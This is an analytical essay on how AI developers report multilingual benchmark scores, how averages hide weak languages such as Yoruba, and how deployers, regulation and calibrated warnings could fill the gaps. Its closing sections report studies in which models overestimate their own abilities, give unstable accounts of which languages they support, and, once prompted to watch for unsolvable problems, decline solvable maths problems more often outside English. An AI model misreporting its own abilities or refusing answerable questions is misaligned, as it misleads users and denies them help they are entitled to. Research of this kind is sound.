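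An average suits the utilitarian aim of the greatest total benefit. In the five-language example, raising English accuracy by one point would correct 70 answers in every 10,000 requests, while raising accuracy in language E from 63% to 83% would correct 20. If both cost the same, improving English helps more people, and a wrong drug dose is just as dangerous in English as in any other language. But following this reasoning can delay work on small languages indefinitely. An average also gives every correct answer equal weight, although someone with no doctor nearby may depend on the assistant more.

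A macro-average gives every language equal weight, so it adds up benefits to languages instead of people. Choudhury and Deshpande link this weighting to the idea that every language has a right to technology, however few people speak it. They note that treating a language as a group of users would require measuring how useful the system is to those people, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure.

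The worst-group score fits the principle of giving priority to the worst off, which is associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People who get wrong answers 37% of the time have a stronger claim to improvement than people who get them 5% of the time. Taken strictly, though, the principle ignores everyone else. An assistant that scored 64% in all five languages would rank above the one in the example, even though it would do much worse in four of them. The worst-group score also depends on a single group's result, and the lowest of many scores is often low partly by chance.

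A measure by the economist Amartya Sen, which Uppadhyay and colleagues also report, is less extreme:

Sen welfare = macro-average × (1 − Gini coefficient)

For five languages, this is the same as an average that gives the worst language a weight of 36%, the next three 28%, 20% and 12%, and the best 4%. The example scores 79.2, and the assistant with 64% everywhere scores 64. The measure also ranks Qwen3.5-4B ahead of Sarvam-30B on the knowledge tests. But few readers could say what 79.2 means.

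A report can also set a minimum acceptable score and state how many languages reach it. If the minimum is 80%, the example assistant passes in four of five languages, and the assistant that scores 64% everywhere passes in none. This suits a hospital, which mainly needs to know whether the assistant is good enough for its purpose. It also avoids rewarding a model for being equally poor in every language.

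But a floor hides differences on either side of it. A language at 79% fails just as one at 30% does, and the floor gives a provider no reason to improve a language that has already passed. The right level depends on the use, since 84% may be enough for recipe ideas but not for drug doses. The pass rate also depends on the weights, because the assistant passes in 80% of its languages, which account for 99% of its traffic.

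Choudhury and Deshpande recommend that researchers state which principle they follow, and the same advice would suit providers. A provider that chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever figure makes its model look best, so providers should publish their choice of summary, weights and any floor before they run the tests.

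## What developers publish now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a single accuracy score of 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, a translated exam. Anthropic names Yoruba as one of the 42 languages, but the card's section on multilingual performance gives no separate score for it.

The section's other test, MILU, covers culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%. Anthropic doesn't break down either test's result by language or subject. It ran both tests at the model's highest effort setting, so a deployer that picks a lower setting to save money may get worse results.

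Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that "Output quality varies by language." This is true of every general assistant and doesn't identify which languages need care. The same sentence appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. It is probably also in the card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between that card's summary of the model's training, where the sentence normally appears, and earlier versions.

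Anthropic gives more useful warnings about other subjects. OfficeQA tests how well a model answers questions from old US Treasury documents, and Anthropic cautions that scores depend heavily on how testers supply the documents. On the harder version, it reports 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 from its own test and cites an outside result of 57.9% for the closely related Claude Fable 5. Readers can use the difference to judge roughly how much to discount the headline score.

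### What an average of 94% allows

Suppose all the languages in a test but one have the same score. Then

lowest score = shared score − n × (shared score − average)

where n is the number of languages. If 41 languages score 95%, the remaining one scores 95 − 42 × 1, or 53%, and the average is still 94.0%. The same average would result if 37 languages scored 97% and five scored about 72%, or if all 42 scored 94%.

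If a provider tests more languages but still publishes only the average, a poor score in one language becomes harder to detect. On MILU, if ten of the 11 languages scored 95%, the last would have to score 73% to bring the average down to 93.0%. With more languages scoring 95%, the last could score even lower and the average would be the same.

The calculation shows that Fable 5.1 could score 53% in at least one of the 42 languages and still have the published figure, but nothing suggests that it does.

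Average scores can also hide how the gap between two models varies by language. Anthropic reports 89.0% on Global MMLU for Claude Sonnet 5, five points below Fable 5.1. The gap could be five points in every language, or 21 points in ten languages and zero in the other 32. A hospital with Igbo-speaking patients would want to know which, because in the second case Sonnet 5 might be just as good as Fable 5.1 in Igbo or far worse.

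Small improvements are even harder to interpret. Fable 5.1's average was 0.4 points higher than Fable 5's 93.6%. The average could rise by that much even if Yoruba fell by 16 points, as long as every other language rose by 0.8.

The 0.4-point difference between Fable 5 and its successor may not reflect a difference between the models. In June, Anthropic reported an average of 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards. That average differs from Fable 5's by just as much.

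Anthropic ran Global MMLU only once for each model, but chance probably doesn't explain that difference. The test has about 14,000 questions in each language, and if Anthropic used all of them, random variation between runs would typically move the average by a few hundredths of a point. The set-up is a more likely cause. In June Anthropic limited each response to 32,768 tokens, and it mentions no such limit for the September results. A limit could lower scores most in languages whose text takes many tokens, if the model reasons in those languages, but checking this would require scores for each language.

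The multilingual results in the September card also lack intervals, although Anthropic gives 95% intervals for the medical test HealthBench in the section just before.

### Claude's scores by language

In October 2025, Anthropic's page for developers listed scores in 14 languages for five models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4. The questions come from OpenAI's translated version of MMLU. Anthropic says professional human translators translated them, which agrees with Han and colleagues' account of the test.

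The table shows a selection of the scores. Each is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

| Language | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
| German | 97.1 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 80.1 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 72.9 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 64.7 |
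| Yoruba | 78.9 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 46.1 |
| Average of all 14 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 84.5 |

Anthropic did not publish the averages in the last row. If it had published only those averages, readers would have seen 95.1% for Opus 4 but not that its Yoruba score was 16 points lower.

An average can rise while the score for one language falls. Sonnet 4's average was slightly higher than the older Sonnet 3.7's, but its Swahili score was 2.1 points lower. These scores are relative to English, so they also fall when a model improves in English and stays level in the other language. Sonnet 4 is therefore not necessarily worse in Swahili.

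The page leaves out the English scores, so a reader can't work out how often the answers are right. Opus 4's accuracy in Yoruba would be 71% if it scored 90% in English, but 63% if it scored 80%.

The text above the table also describes the results too favorably. Anthropic writes that Claude maintains "consistent relative performance" across widely spoken and lower-resource languages. This is accurate for Opus 4's 12 highest-scoring languages, which all fall between 95% and 98%, but not for Swahili or Yoruba, and it is even less accurate for Haiku 3.5. On the same page, Anthropic encourages developers to test any languages that matter to them. This is sensible advice, but a hospital needs enough staff to follow it.

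The September card covers three times as many languages as the older page but gives a Yoruba speaker less information. It also leaves out INCLUDE, a test whose questions come from regional exams in 44 languages, and Anthropic gives no reason in the section on languages. In June, Anthropic reported INCLUDE as a third test, on which Mythos 5 averaged 90.5%, and the July card for Opus 5 has the same three tests.

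Of the three benchmarks, INCLUDE had the lowest average for Mythos 5. It was also the only one with locally written questions in non-English languages from outside India. Without it, the section's only evidence on Yoruba, Igbo or Chichewa comes from translations of an American exam, and those scores are reported only as part of the average.

### OpenAI, Google and Alibaba

OpenAI has published results for individual languages, though the languages differ between models. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it reported results in English and five African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba). In its 2025 card for GPT-5, it gave a separate score for each of the 14 languages in its translated MMLU, and Yoruba scored lowest. The longer list was an improvement for most readers, but it leaves out Amharic, Hausa and Northern Sotho.

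Google took the opposite approach in its 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives one overall figure for the translated MMLU and one for Global PIQA. Researchers from many countries wrote Global PIQA by hand to test everyday common sense in more than 100 language varieties, so it covers many people whom other tests leave out. In the summary of their 2025 paper, they reported that leading models did well overall but had accuracy gaps of up to 37 points in lower-resource languages, on a test where guessing gives 50%. A single overall figure does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro has similar gaps.

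The Chinese company Alibaba gave the most detail of the four in its 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models. It claimed support for 119 languages and dialects and published separate tables for 12 languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Thai. For a reading test that covered more languages, it grouped 80 by family and left out another 42 because it had not optimised the model for them. Disclosing the omission is better than not mentioning it, but speakers of those 42 languages most need a warning, and anyone can download the weights and offer the model to them.

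| Document | Languages | Scores published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o card (2024) | 5 African languages and English | One for each language |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card (2025) | 14 | One for each language |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro card (2025) | 14 in one test, over 100 varieties in another | One average per test |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 report (2025) | 80 in the widest test | One for each of 12 languages; the widest test by language family |
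| Anthropic, developer page (October 2025) | 14 | One for each language, relative to English |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 card (June 2026) | 42, 11 and 44 in three tests | One average per test |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card (September 2026) | 42 and 11 in two tests | One average per test |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have all released newer models since, so their rows show what each company published at the time. A fair ranking of the developers would need documents from the same months. The table does show that a document can list many languages without reporting a score for each, and the documents that list the most languages mostly give the least detail about any one of them.

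Developers rarely report performance by language variety. Anthropic's developer page specifies Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, but these labels identify the version of the test. The page doesn't compare Brazilian with European Portuguese, or one regional form of Spanish with another.

### What outsiders add

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared how developers and outsiders evaluate the social effects of AI models, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and differences in performance between groups. It drew on 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, 183 evaluations published after release, and interviews with developers. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics, non-profit organisations and other outsiders covered bias and performance gaps more broadly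 and more rigorously.

The survey is only indirect evidence that developers' reporting has become thinner, because it found a decline in reporting on bias, not in reporting of scores by language. The change in language reporting is mixed. OpenAI went from testing five African languages to testing 14 languages worldwide, and Anthropic went from 14 to 42. Over the same period, Anthropic dropped a test of local knowledge from its cards and began reporting an average instead of a score for each language, so readers now learn less about how its model did in each one.

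Outsiders fill part of the gap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes scores by language for models from many developers, so readers don't have to compare tests that each company ran differently. INCLUDE-2.0, an academic test, goes further, with results for Claude Opus 4.7 in 91 languages. The model's macro-average was 74.5%, 16 points below the 90.5% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 on the original INCLUDE. Some of that difference may arise because Mythos 5 is a later model, but the choice of languages and questions probably accounts for a good part of it.

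Outside tests arrive late, however. INCLUDE-2.0 covers Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A hospital that chooses a model within a month of the model's release usually has only the developer's figures. Outsiders also can't see which languages a developer tested but did not report.

### Why developers might publish only an average

In interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, developers indicated that disclosures about matters such as the origin of training data and the labour behind it often get low priority unless they help sell the product or a regulator requires them. The same plausibly applies to scores by language, though this is an inference. The contents list of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has headings for coding, cybersecurity, science and data privacy, but none for languages.

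The other explanations are all inferred. One is that the tests are now so easy that the best models score about the same. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, for example, are within 1.5 points of one another on Global MMLU. This would be a reasonable ground for replacing a test, and may be why INCLUDE was dropped. It doesn't explain withholding the scores by language, since the same test can still show a difference between a model's scores in Spanish and Yoruba.

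Translation errors could make the model look worse in Igbo than it is, but the same errors are already in the average, where nobody can allow for them. A developer worried that the scores would mislead could publish them and explain their weakness, as Anthropic did in its note on OfficeQA.

Companies may also avoid publishing scores for individual languages because rivals could quote a low score and customers could hesitate after seeing it. There is no direct evidence that this influenced any of the four companies, and OpenAI and Alibaba published scores by language despite the same incentive.

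Lack of space is a weak explanation for leaving out the individual scores for the 42 languages. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages. For BenchCAD, a test of turning images of machine parts into design code, it charts results with and without tools at several effort levels, each averaged over five runs. Cost is also a weak explanation. Anthropic had to mark the model's answers in every language to calculate the average, so a table of the scores would need no further testing.

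## Who should measure and who should tell

Anthropic gives a hospital that builds an assistant on Claude Fable 5.1 one score averaged across 42 languages. If Anthropic published all 42 scores, the hospital would learn how well the model answers exam questions in Yoruba, but not how well its own assistant explains discharge instructions to Yoruba-speaking patients. Measuring that requires the provider's knowledge of the model, the hospital's record of the messages and a Yoruba speaker.

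### Where knowledge gets lost

The provider can test any version of its model in any language before release, and it knows which languages it didn't test. But it often can't see how customers use the model. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the provider sees none of the traffic. When requests pass through the provider's servers, contracts often restrict what it may keep or read.

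The deployer can see the messages and the answers. It also adds its own instructions, documents and software, which can lower accuracy in ways the provider never sees, as happened with the Indian financial-advice service. But the hospital's staff may not read Yoruba, and they can't see results the provider chose not to publish.

The patient can tell whether the answer is in natural Yoruba and whether it deals with her question. She often can't tell whether the dose is right, which is why she asked. If the answer confuses her, she may phone the ward or give up, and her short conversation will look like a success in the log. A thumbs-down would record that she was unhappy but not why.

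### What Raman and colleagues ask of each party

Raman and colleagues treat fairness, like safety, as dependent on how people use a model, not as a property of the model itself. A change that helps one use can damage another. For example, a model "de-biased" to avoid racist language may no longer be able to find the clauses in old US property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Researchers also know little about how training choices affect the products that other companies build on a model. Raman and colleagues therefore ask providers and deployers for information rather than setting a target for outcomes.

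Providers should study how their development choices affect fairness, including which biases persist after someone adapts the model and whether adaptation can reduce them. A provider that can't afford this research should disclose more, so that outsiders can do it. Providers should also disclose which deployers they supply and in what fields. Otherwise, when a product treats a group badly, the provider and the deployer can each blame the other. A list of customers would also show whether many employers, schools and landlords rely on the same model, which could expose one person to the same error repeatedly. Raman and colleagues do not call for disclosure of training data, because companies often treat it as secret and researchers don't yet know how to interpret it.

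Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, what people use the product for, and how it personalises answers, including how much of a user's history it keeps. Some of this need not be public. Demographic data could go only to auditors and government agencies, and each user could see the details of their own personalisation. Requirements would be lighter for small deployers and heavier where errors could do serious harm.

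Deployers should also evaluate their products before and after launch. Benchmarks can reveal differences in accuracy before anyone gets hurt, while incident reports show what happens in real use. But incident reports depend on users noticing the problem, and a Yoruba speaker who gets a fluent answer with the wrong dose may not realize it is wrong. Raman and colleagues also want outside evaluators involved, because a company's own staff share its assumptions and incentives. Outsiders often lack the necessary data, though. OpenAI's study of how its chatbot responds to users from different backgrounds, for example, relied on sensitive internal records.

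This division of work suits hiring or lending, where fairness depends heavily on the decision, better than it suits languages. A model that can't read Yoruba will fail Yoruba speakers in every product, and the provider can discover that once for everyone. If 300 deployers each wrote and checked their own 400 medical questions in Yoruba, they would need 120,000 questions. Raman and colleagues accept that general reporting by providers can show deployers where to look for problems. Providers should treat such reporting as a central duty when it concerns languages.

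### How well deployers know their users

Raman and colleagues give deployers so much of the work because deployers are closer to users. In the published version of their paper, they concede that deployers may "still lack comprehensive knowledge of all use cases". Some deployers know hardly anything about who is writing. A bank knows its customers' ages and addresses and perhaps their preferred language, but a shop with a chat box on its website knows only what visitors type. Microsoft, which the paper gives as an example of a deployer, offers Copilot in office software that people use to write about almost anything, so it probably can't list their needs any better than OpenAI can. When a provider runs its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, no separate deployer is closer to the users.

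Small deployers may also have too little traffic to measure performance. A clinic that gets 12 messages a month in Polish can't estimate its assistant's accuracy in Polish, but a provider that serves a thousand such clinics could if it had permission to use the messages.

It still makes sense to involve deployers, but for a narrower reason. Even without a list of users, deployers know what a correct answer looks like in their own business, and most can read the messages.

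### Measuring from the message log

Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 20,000 messages a month, including 18,000 in English and 100 in Yoruba. The hospital can start by running language-detection software on the log. If the software correctly labels 90 of the Yoruba messages but also labels 0.5% of the English ones as Yoruba, it will label 180 messages as Yoruba, and half of them will be in English. This problem is worst for rare languages, because even a small error rate on English produces many false labels relative to the correct ones. A Yoruba speaker needs to confirm the labels and should also look through the messages the software could not identify, since some will mix languages.

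A random sample of 200 messages from the whole log would contain about one Yoruba message, so the hospital should sample each language separately. It might grade all 90 confirmed Yoruba messages and 200 English ones.

Few people can judge both whether an answer in Yoruba is clear and whether the dose it gives is right, so a Yoruba speaker may have to check the clarity and then translate the answer for a pharmacist to check the dose. Local health workers can also help decide what a good answer is. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project involved Indian community health workers in developing a set of tests called Samiksha. The developers learned which terms people use and how long they like replies to be.

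Say the graders accept 60 of the 90 Yoruba answers and 180 of the 200 English ones.

| Language | Answers accepted | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| Yoruba | 60 of 90 | 67% | 56–76% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the Yoruba speakers may have asked harder questions. To check, the hospital can have the Yoruba speakers' 90 questions translated into English and put the translations to the assistant. If the assistant scores about 90% on them, the language is probably the problem. If it scores about 67%, the questions are probably harder.

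The log also leaves out people who never used the assistant. The hospital can compare the log with other records, such as interpreter bookings. If 3% of patients need a Yoruba interpreter but only 0.5% of messages are in Yoruba, many of those patients are probably avoiding the assistant, writing in English or asking a relative to write for them.

The hospital can then send the provider a short report that gives, for each language and type of question, the number of answers graded, the number accepted, the common errors and the model version. The report doesn't need to include any messages. The provider could combine reports from many hospitals, for example with SureMap's method for pooling small samples. Deployers have little reason to do this work for the provider, so the provider might have to offer free grading tools or a discount.

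These measurements also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 in September and released Fable 5.2 in November. A hospital that needs a month to collect 90 messages and another to grade the answers would finish about when its provider releases a new version. It can save time by keeping the messages, with the patients' permission, and running them again on each new model.

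### Risks to the people in the sample

All this requires somebody to read private messages. Raman and colleagues cite research that found details of sexual preferences and drug use in published collections of chatbot conversations. Small language communities face an extra risk. A grader from the local Yoruba community may recognise the patient even after the hospital has removed the names, so graders from another city would be safer.

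Raman and colleagues recommend that organisations collect only the attributes they need and handle them separately from other data. Hospital staff could attach the language label to a copy of the message in the test sample and leave the patient's record unchanged. The hospital can delete the test sample, whereas a permanent language field on every account could later help someone search for immigrants.

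Publishing the results can also expose people. If a clinic reports four messages in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, local readers may guess which family wrote them. The clinic can combine several months of messages, or say only that it received too few to report. The provider would still learn from that entry that people use the assistant in Tigrinya. Another option is to pay Tigrinya speakers to write questions on the same subjects. Their questions will be less realistic than patients' own, but nobody has to read a patient's messages.

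European data protection law places special limits on the use of health data and data that reveals ethnic origin. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis for certain processing meant to detect bias. This may make it easier to test for bias lawfully, but it does not require anyone to do so.

### What European law requires

The AI Act requires results by group only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The requirement appears in Article 13, which covers the instructions for deployers, and in Annex IV, which lists what the provider must document for the authorities. Annex IV includes the system's accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on.

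Neither provision applies yet. National Law Review reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

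Even then, the rules will leave out most uses of a general assistant. The assistant that a mother asks about her child's fever would probably not count as high-risk, because its provider doesn't market it for a purpose on the Act's list. A company that builds a high-risk product decides which groups the product is for, so it could avoid reporting a poor Yoruba score by stating that the product is intended for English speakers, even if it knows others will use it.

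Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. A company with a high-risk product could argue that this entitles it to scores by language, but the Act doesn't list these scores among the required information. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, doesn't include them either. It covers matters such as the model's size, training data and energy use, and how the provider dealt with biases in the data.

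European law requires the company that builds the final high-risk product to report how well it works for different groups. The model's provider has no equivalent duty, although it can test many languages most cheaply.

### The New Delhi commitments

Developers have made a voluntary promise that comes closer. They announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026 at a summit hosted by India. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) counts thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, also names Google, Microsoft and Cohere.

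The signatories promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes India's technology ministry as saying that companies and governments will develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages.

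In these accounts, only the promise about usage involves publishing anything. The Asia Group says the usage information is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through channels such as the one described in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). That framework is also voluntary and covers how organisations govern AI and manage its risks. A company could probably use it to report that it had tested more languages without giving any scores.

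Anthropic's record since February is mixed. According to the Asia Group, Anthropic is working with three organisations in India on locally relevant tests. But its September system card gave only averages and dropped the INCLUDE benchmark.

Bhatia and colleagues call the commitments a "massive step forward" but worry that they could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved. They also want independent evaluation, and object that some companies' access schemes let the company choose who evaluates it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also favors detailed results. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which concerns tests for weapons and hacking risks, recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or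 script where relevant, instead of a single overall score.

### Canadian guidance for evaluators

Providers, deployers and outside testers can all follow the advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED). It is part of a series by an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. The paper advises evaluators to state the question the test is meant to answer, the uses it applies to, the languages it includes, how the prompts are written, and whether any correct answers vary by region or over time. It also advises them to give the model's version and settings, say how far people checked any automatic marking, and disclose their ties to the developer.

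The guidance also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, but it does not recommend reporting scores by group. An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still publish one average for 42 languages. The guidance does distinguish between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. This would suit the hospital well, since it could publish its scores for larger languages, show an auditor the results for very small groups, and send the provider details of the errors.

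### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A provider that must publish every gap it finds can avoid embarrassment by not testing for them. Suppose one provider tests 42 languages and reports a worst score of 53%, while another tests five European languages and reports a worst score of 91%. A hurried buyer may choose the second provider, even if that provider's model is worse in all 42 languages. Poor scores could also become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against testing.

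The objection is plausible, but there seems to be little direct evidence on it. A duty could also have the opposite effect, because the developers interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* indicated that some disclosures get low priority unless they help sales or a regulator requires them.

If regulators require providers to disclose only the gaps they have found, the easiest way to comply is not to test. A better rule would fix the list of languages and subjects in advance and require an entry for each, even if the entry is "never tested". The provider with five languages would then have to mark 37 entries "never tested". Outside testing would further weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because someone else could publish a score for Yoruba even if the provider declined to test it.

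The objection is stronger for exploratory work. Engineers who search a model's errors for patterns will find many that are due to chance, and a duty to publish every one would give them a good reason to stop searching. The duty should therefore cover the tests on the agreed list and any exploratory findings that a retest confirms. Serious dangers should be an exception. If an engineer finds that the assistant drops the word "not" from Yoruba dosage instructions, the hospitals using it need to know that day.

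## Telling the user during the conversation

A hospital that learns of a fault can warn its staff, but the mother asking about her child's fever will probably never see a published table of subgroup results. She may not know whose model she is using, and she has no reason to look for the table, which is probably in English and deep in a long document. A warning from the assistant could reach her before she acts on the answer, because she is already reading its replies.

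### Four kinds of message

| Kind of message | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice for a language | "Answers in Yoruba are less reliable than answers in English." | A score for the language |
| Warning for a language and subject together | "In tests, about 3 in 10 medical answers in Yoruba were wrong. Check doses with a pharmacist." | A score for the combination, and software that recognises the subject |
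| Stated confidence for each answer | "This answer has about a 60% chance of being right." | Confidence that matches accuracy in Yoruba |
| Declining to answer | "This assistant does not give doses in Yoruba. Please call the ward." | A rule for when an answer is too risky |

A fixed notice is the easiest to implement, but it appears with recipes as well as drug doses. A warning triggered by the subject appears less often, though the software will sometimes fail to recognize a medical question. Both describe average performance, so a user can't tell from either one whether a particular answer is wrong.

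### Measuring whether confidence is accurate

A stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

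ECE = (n₁ ÷ N) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂ ÷ N) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

where n₁ is the number of answers in the first bin and N is the total. Suppose an assistant answers 100 medical questions in Yoruba. It has an average confidence of 90% on 60 of them and gets 39 right, or 65%. On the other 40, its average confidence is 60% and it gets 20 right, or 50%. The ECE is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10, or 19 points.

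A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's reported confidence is useful. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every answer. Its ECE is almost zero, but users can't tell which answers to check. Testers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50% is no better than chance.

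### Whether confidence falls as accuracy falls

Models' confidence usually falls in languages where they are less accurate, but by less than their accuracy does. Across the 25 models that Du and colleagues tested, accuracy in 13 languages averaged 3.5 points below English, while confidence averaged only 1.8 points below. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9. The mismatch also varied by type of task. On reasoning tasks, both fell by 1.4 points, but on knowledge tasks accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

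A provider can correct for this by setting a separate confidence threshold for each language. Du and colleagues found that 200 labelled questions per language were enough to bring accuracy among accepted answers close to the 95% target. But only 60% of the models' Tamil answers were then accepted, compared with 85% of their English answers.

Grimbly's results for African languages are much worse. The study tested open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, on exam questions that professionals had translated into 16 African languages. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages. If confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, a warning that catches half of the wrong answers would also flag about 10% of the right ones in English and about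 36% in the African languages.

Grimbly also calculated what share of questions a model could answer if it skipped those with the lowest confidence until its error rate was no higher than in English. The average was 7.6%. It would have been about 51% if the model had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall. Recalibrating the scores cut the ECE from 43 points to about 5 but left the share of answerable questions unchanged, because it did not change which answers had the highest confidence. A provider could therefore truthfully report good calibration in Yoruba and still be unable to tell which answers users should be warned about.

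The cause may be the difficulty of the questions more than their language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only 54% of the time. Frontier models may do better, since fewer questions are hard for them.

Most of these figures use the probability a model assigns to each answer option, which users don't see. When Grimbly asked models to state a percentage instead, the ECE rose from 43 to 56 points in the African languages but was about the same in English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the methods they compared. They tested 23 versions of open models in seven widely spoken languages, and calibration was best in English, though not significantly better than in French. Phrases such as "probably"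 did somewhat better than percentages, but had an ECE of 49 points in a smaller test with open-ended answers, which are closer to everyday use.

Models can also be underconfident in languages other than English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models that judged how hard texts were to read had an average confidence of 0.77 on non-English texts and 0.81 on English ones. The researchers suggest the models may have been underconfident on the non-English texts. A provider therefore can't apply one correction to every language and task.

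### Asking a model about its own weaknesses

Letting the assistant tell users which languages it handles well would be simple but unreliable, because its answers change with the wording of the question. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) asked five models to list the languages they support, wording the question in 20 ways. GPT-5.4 named 187 languages in at least one reply but only 28 in all 20. Llama 4 Maverick named 183 in at least one reply but only English in all 20. The paper also asked for a sentence in each language, and language-detection software confirmed 134 languages for each model.

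The models also denied having some abilities. Llama 4 Maverick answered that it could not write or speak Welsh, but it correctly translated a Welsh sentence into English. These results may be compatible, since a model can be better at reading a language than writing it, but a user who saw only the denial would not know that the model could read any Welsh.

Other research also gives little reason to rely on a model's account of itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested, including versions of GPT and Claude, overestimated its success rate before attempting a set of tasks. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Song and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found no evidence that the models had special access to their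 own knowledge of grammar.

Another model may be better than the model itself at predicting which of its answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted this for Llama3-70B's answers more accurately than Llama3-70B did. None of these three studies compared a model's predictions about itself across languages, but together with the unstable lists, they suggest that providers should base notices on test results.

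### Declining to answer

Early research on abstaining, or declining to answer, concentrated on English. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods did up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages. One method asked the model for its confidence, but in low-resource languages the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

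Their alternative has the model propose an answer, comment on it in three related languages, and decide whether to give it or abstain. The decision is right if the model answers when it would be correct or abstains when it would be wrong. On translated exam questions, GPT-4 made the right decision 78.5% of the time in high-resource languages and 67.8% in low-resource ones. The method narrowed but did not close the gap between languages, and the models tested are now old.

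Newer models still seldom decline on their own. Mukherjee and colleagues gave five models tasks such as translation and story writing in 203 languages, and let them say when they could not do a task. The models usually attempted more than 94% of the tasks, and often more than 98%, although many of the results were poor.

Encouraging a model to decline can make it reject questions it could have answered. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) describes a test with solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. A prompt that alerted the models to unsolvable problems made them decline far more often. The multilingual models declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. A version of Llama adapted to Greek caught more unsolvable problems in Greek but also declined more solvable ones.

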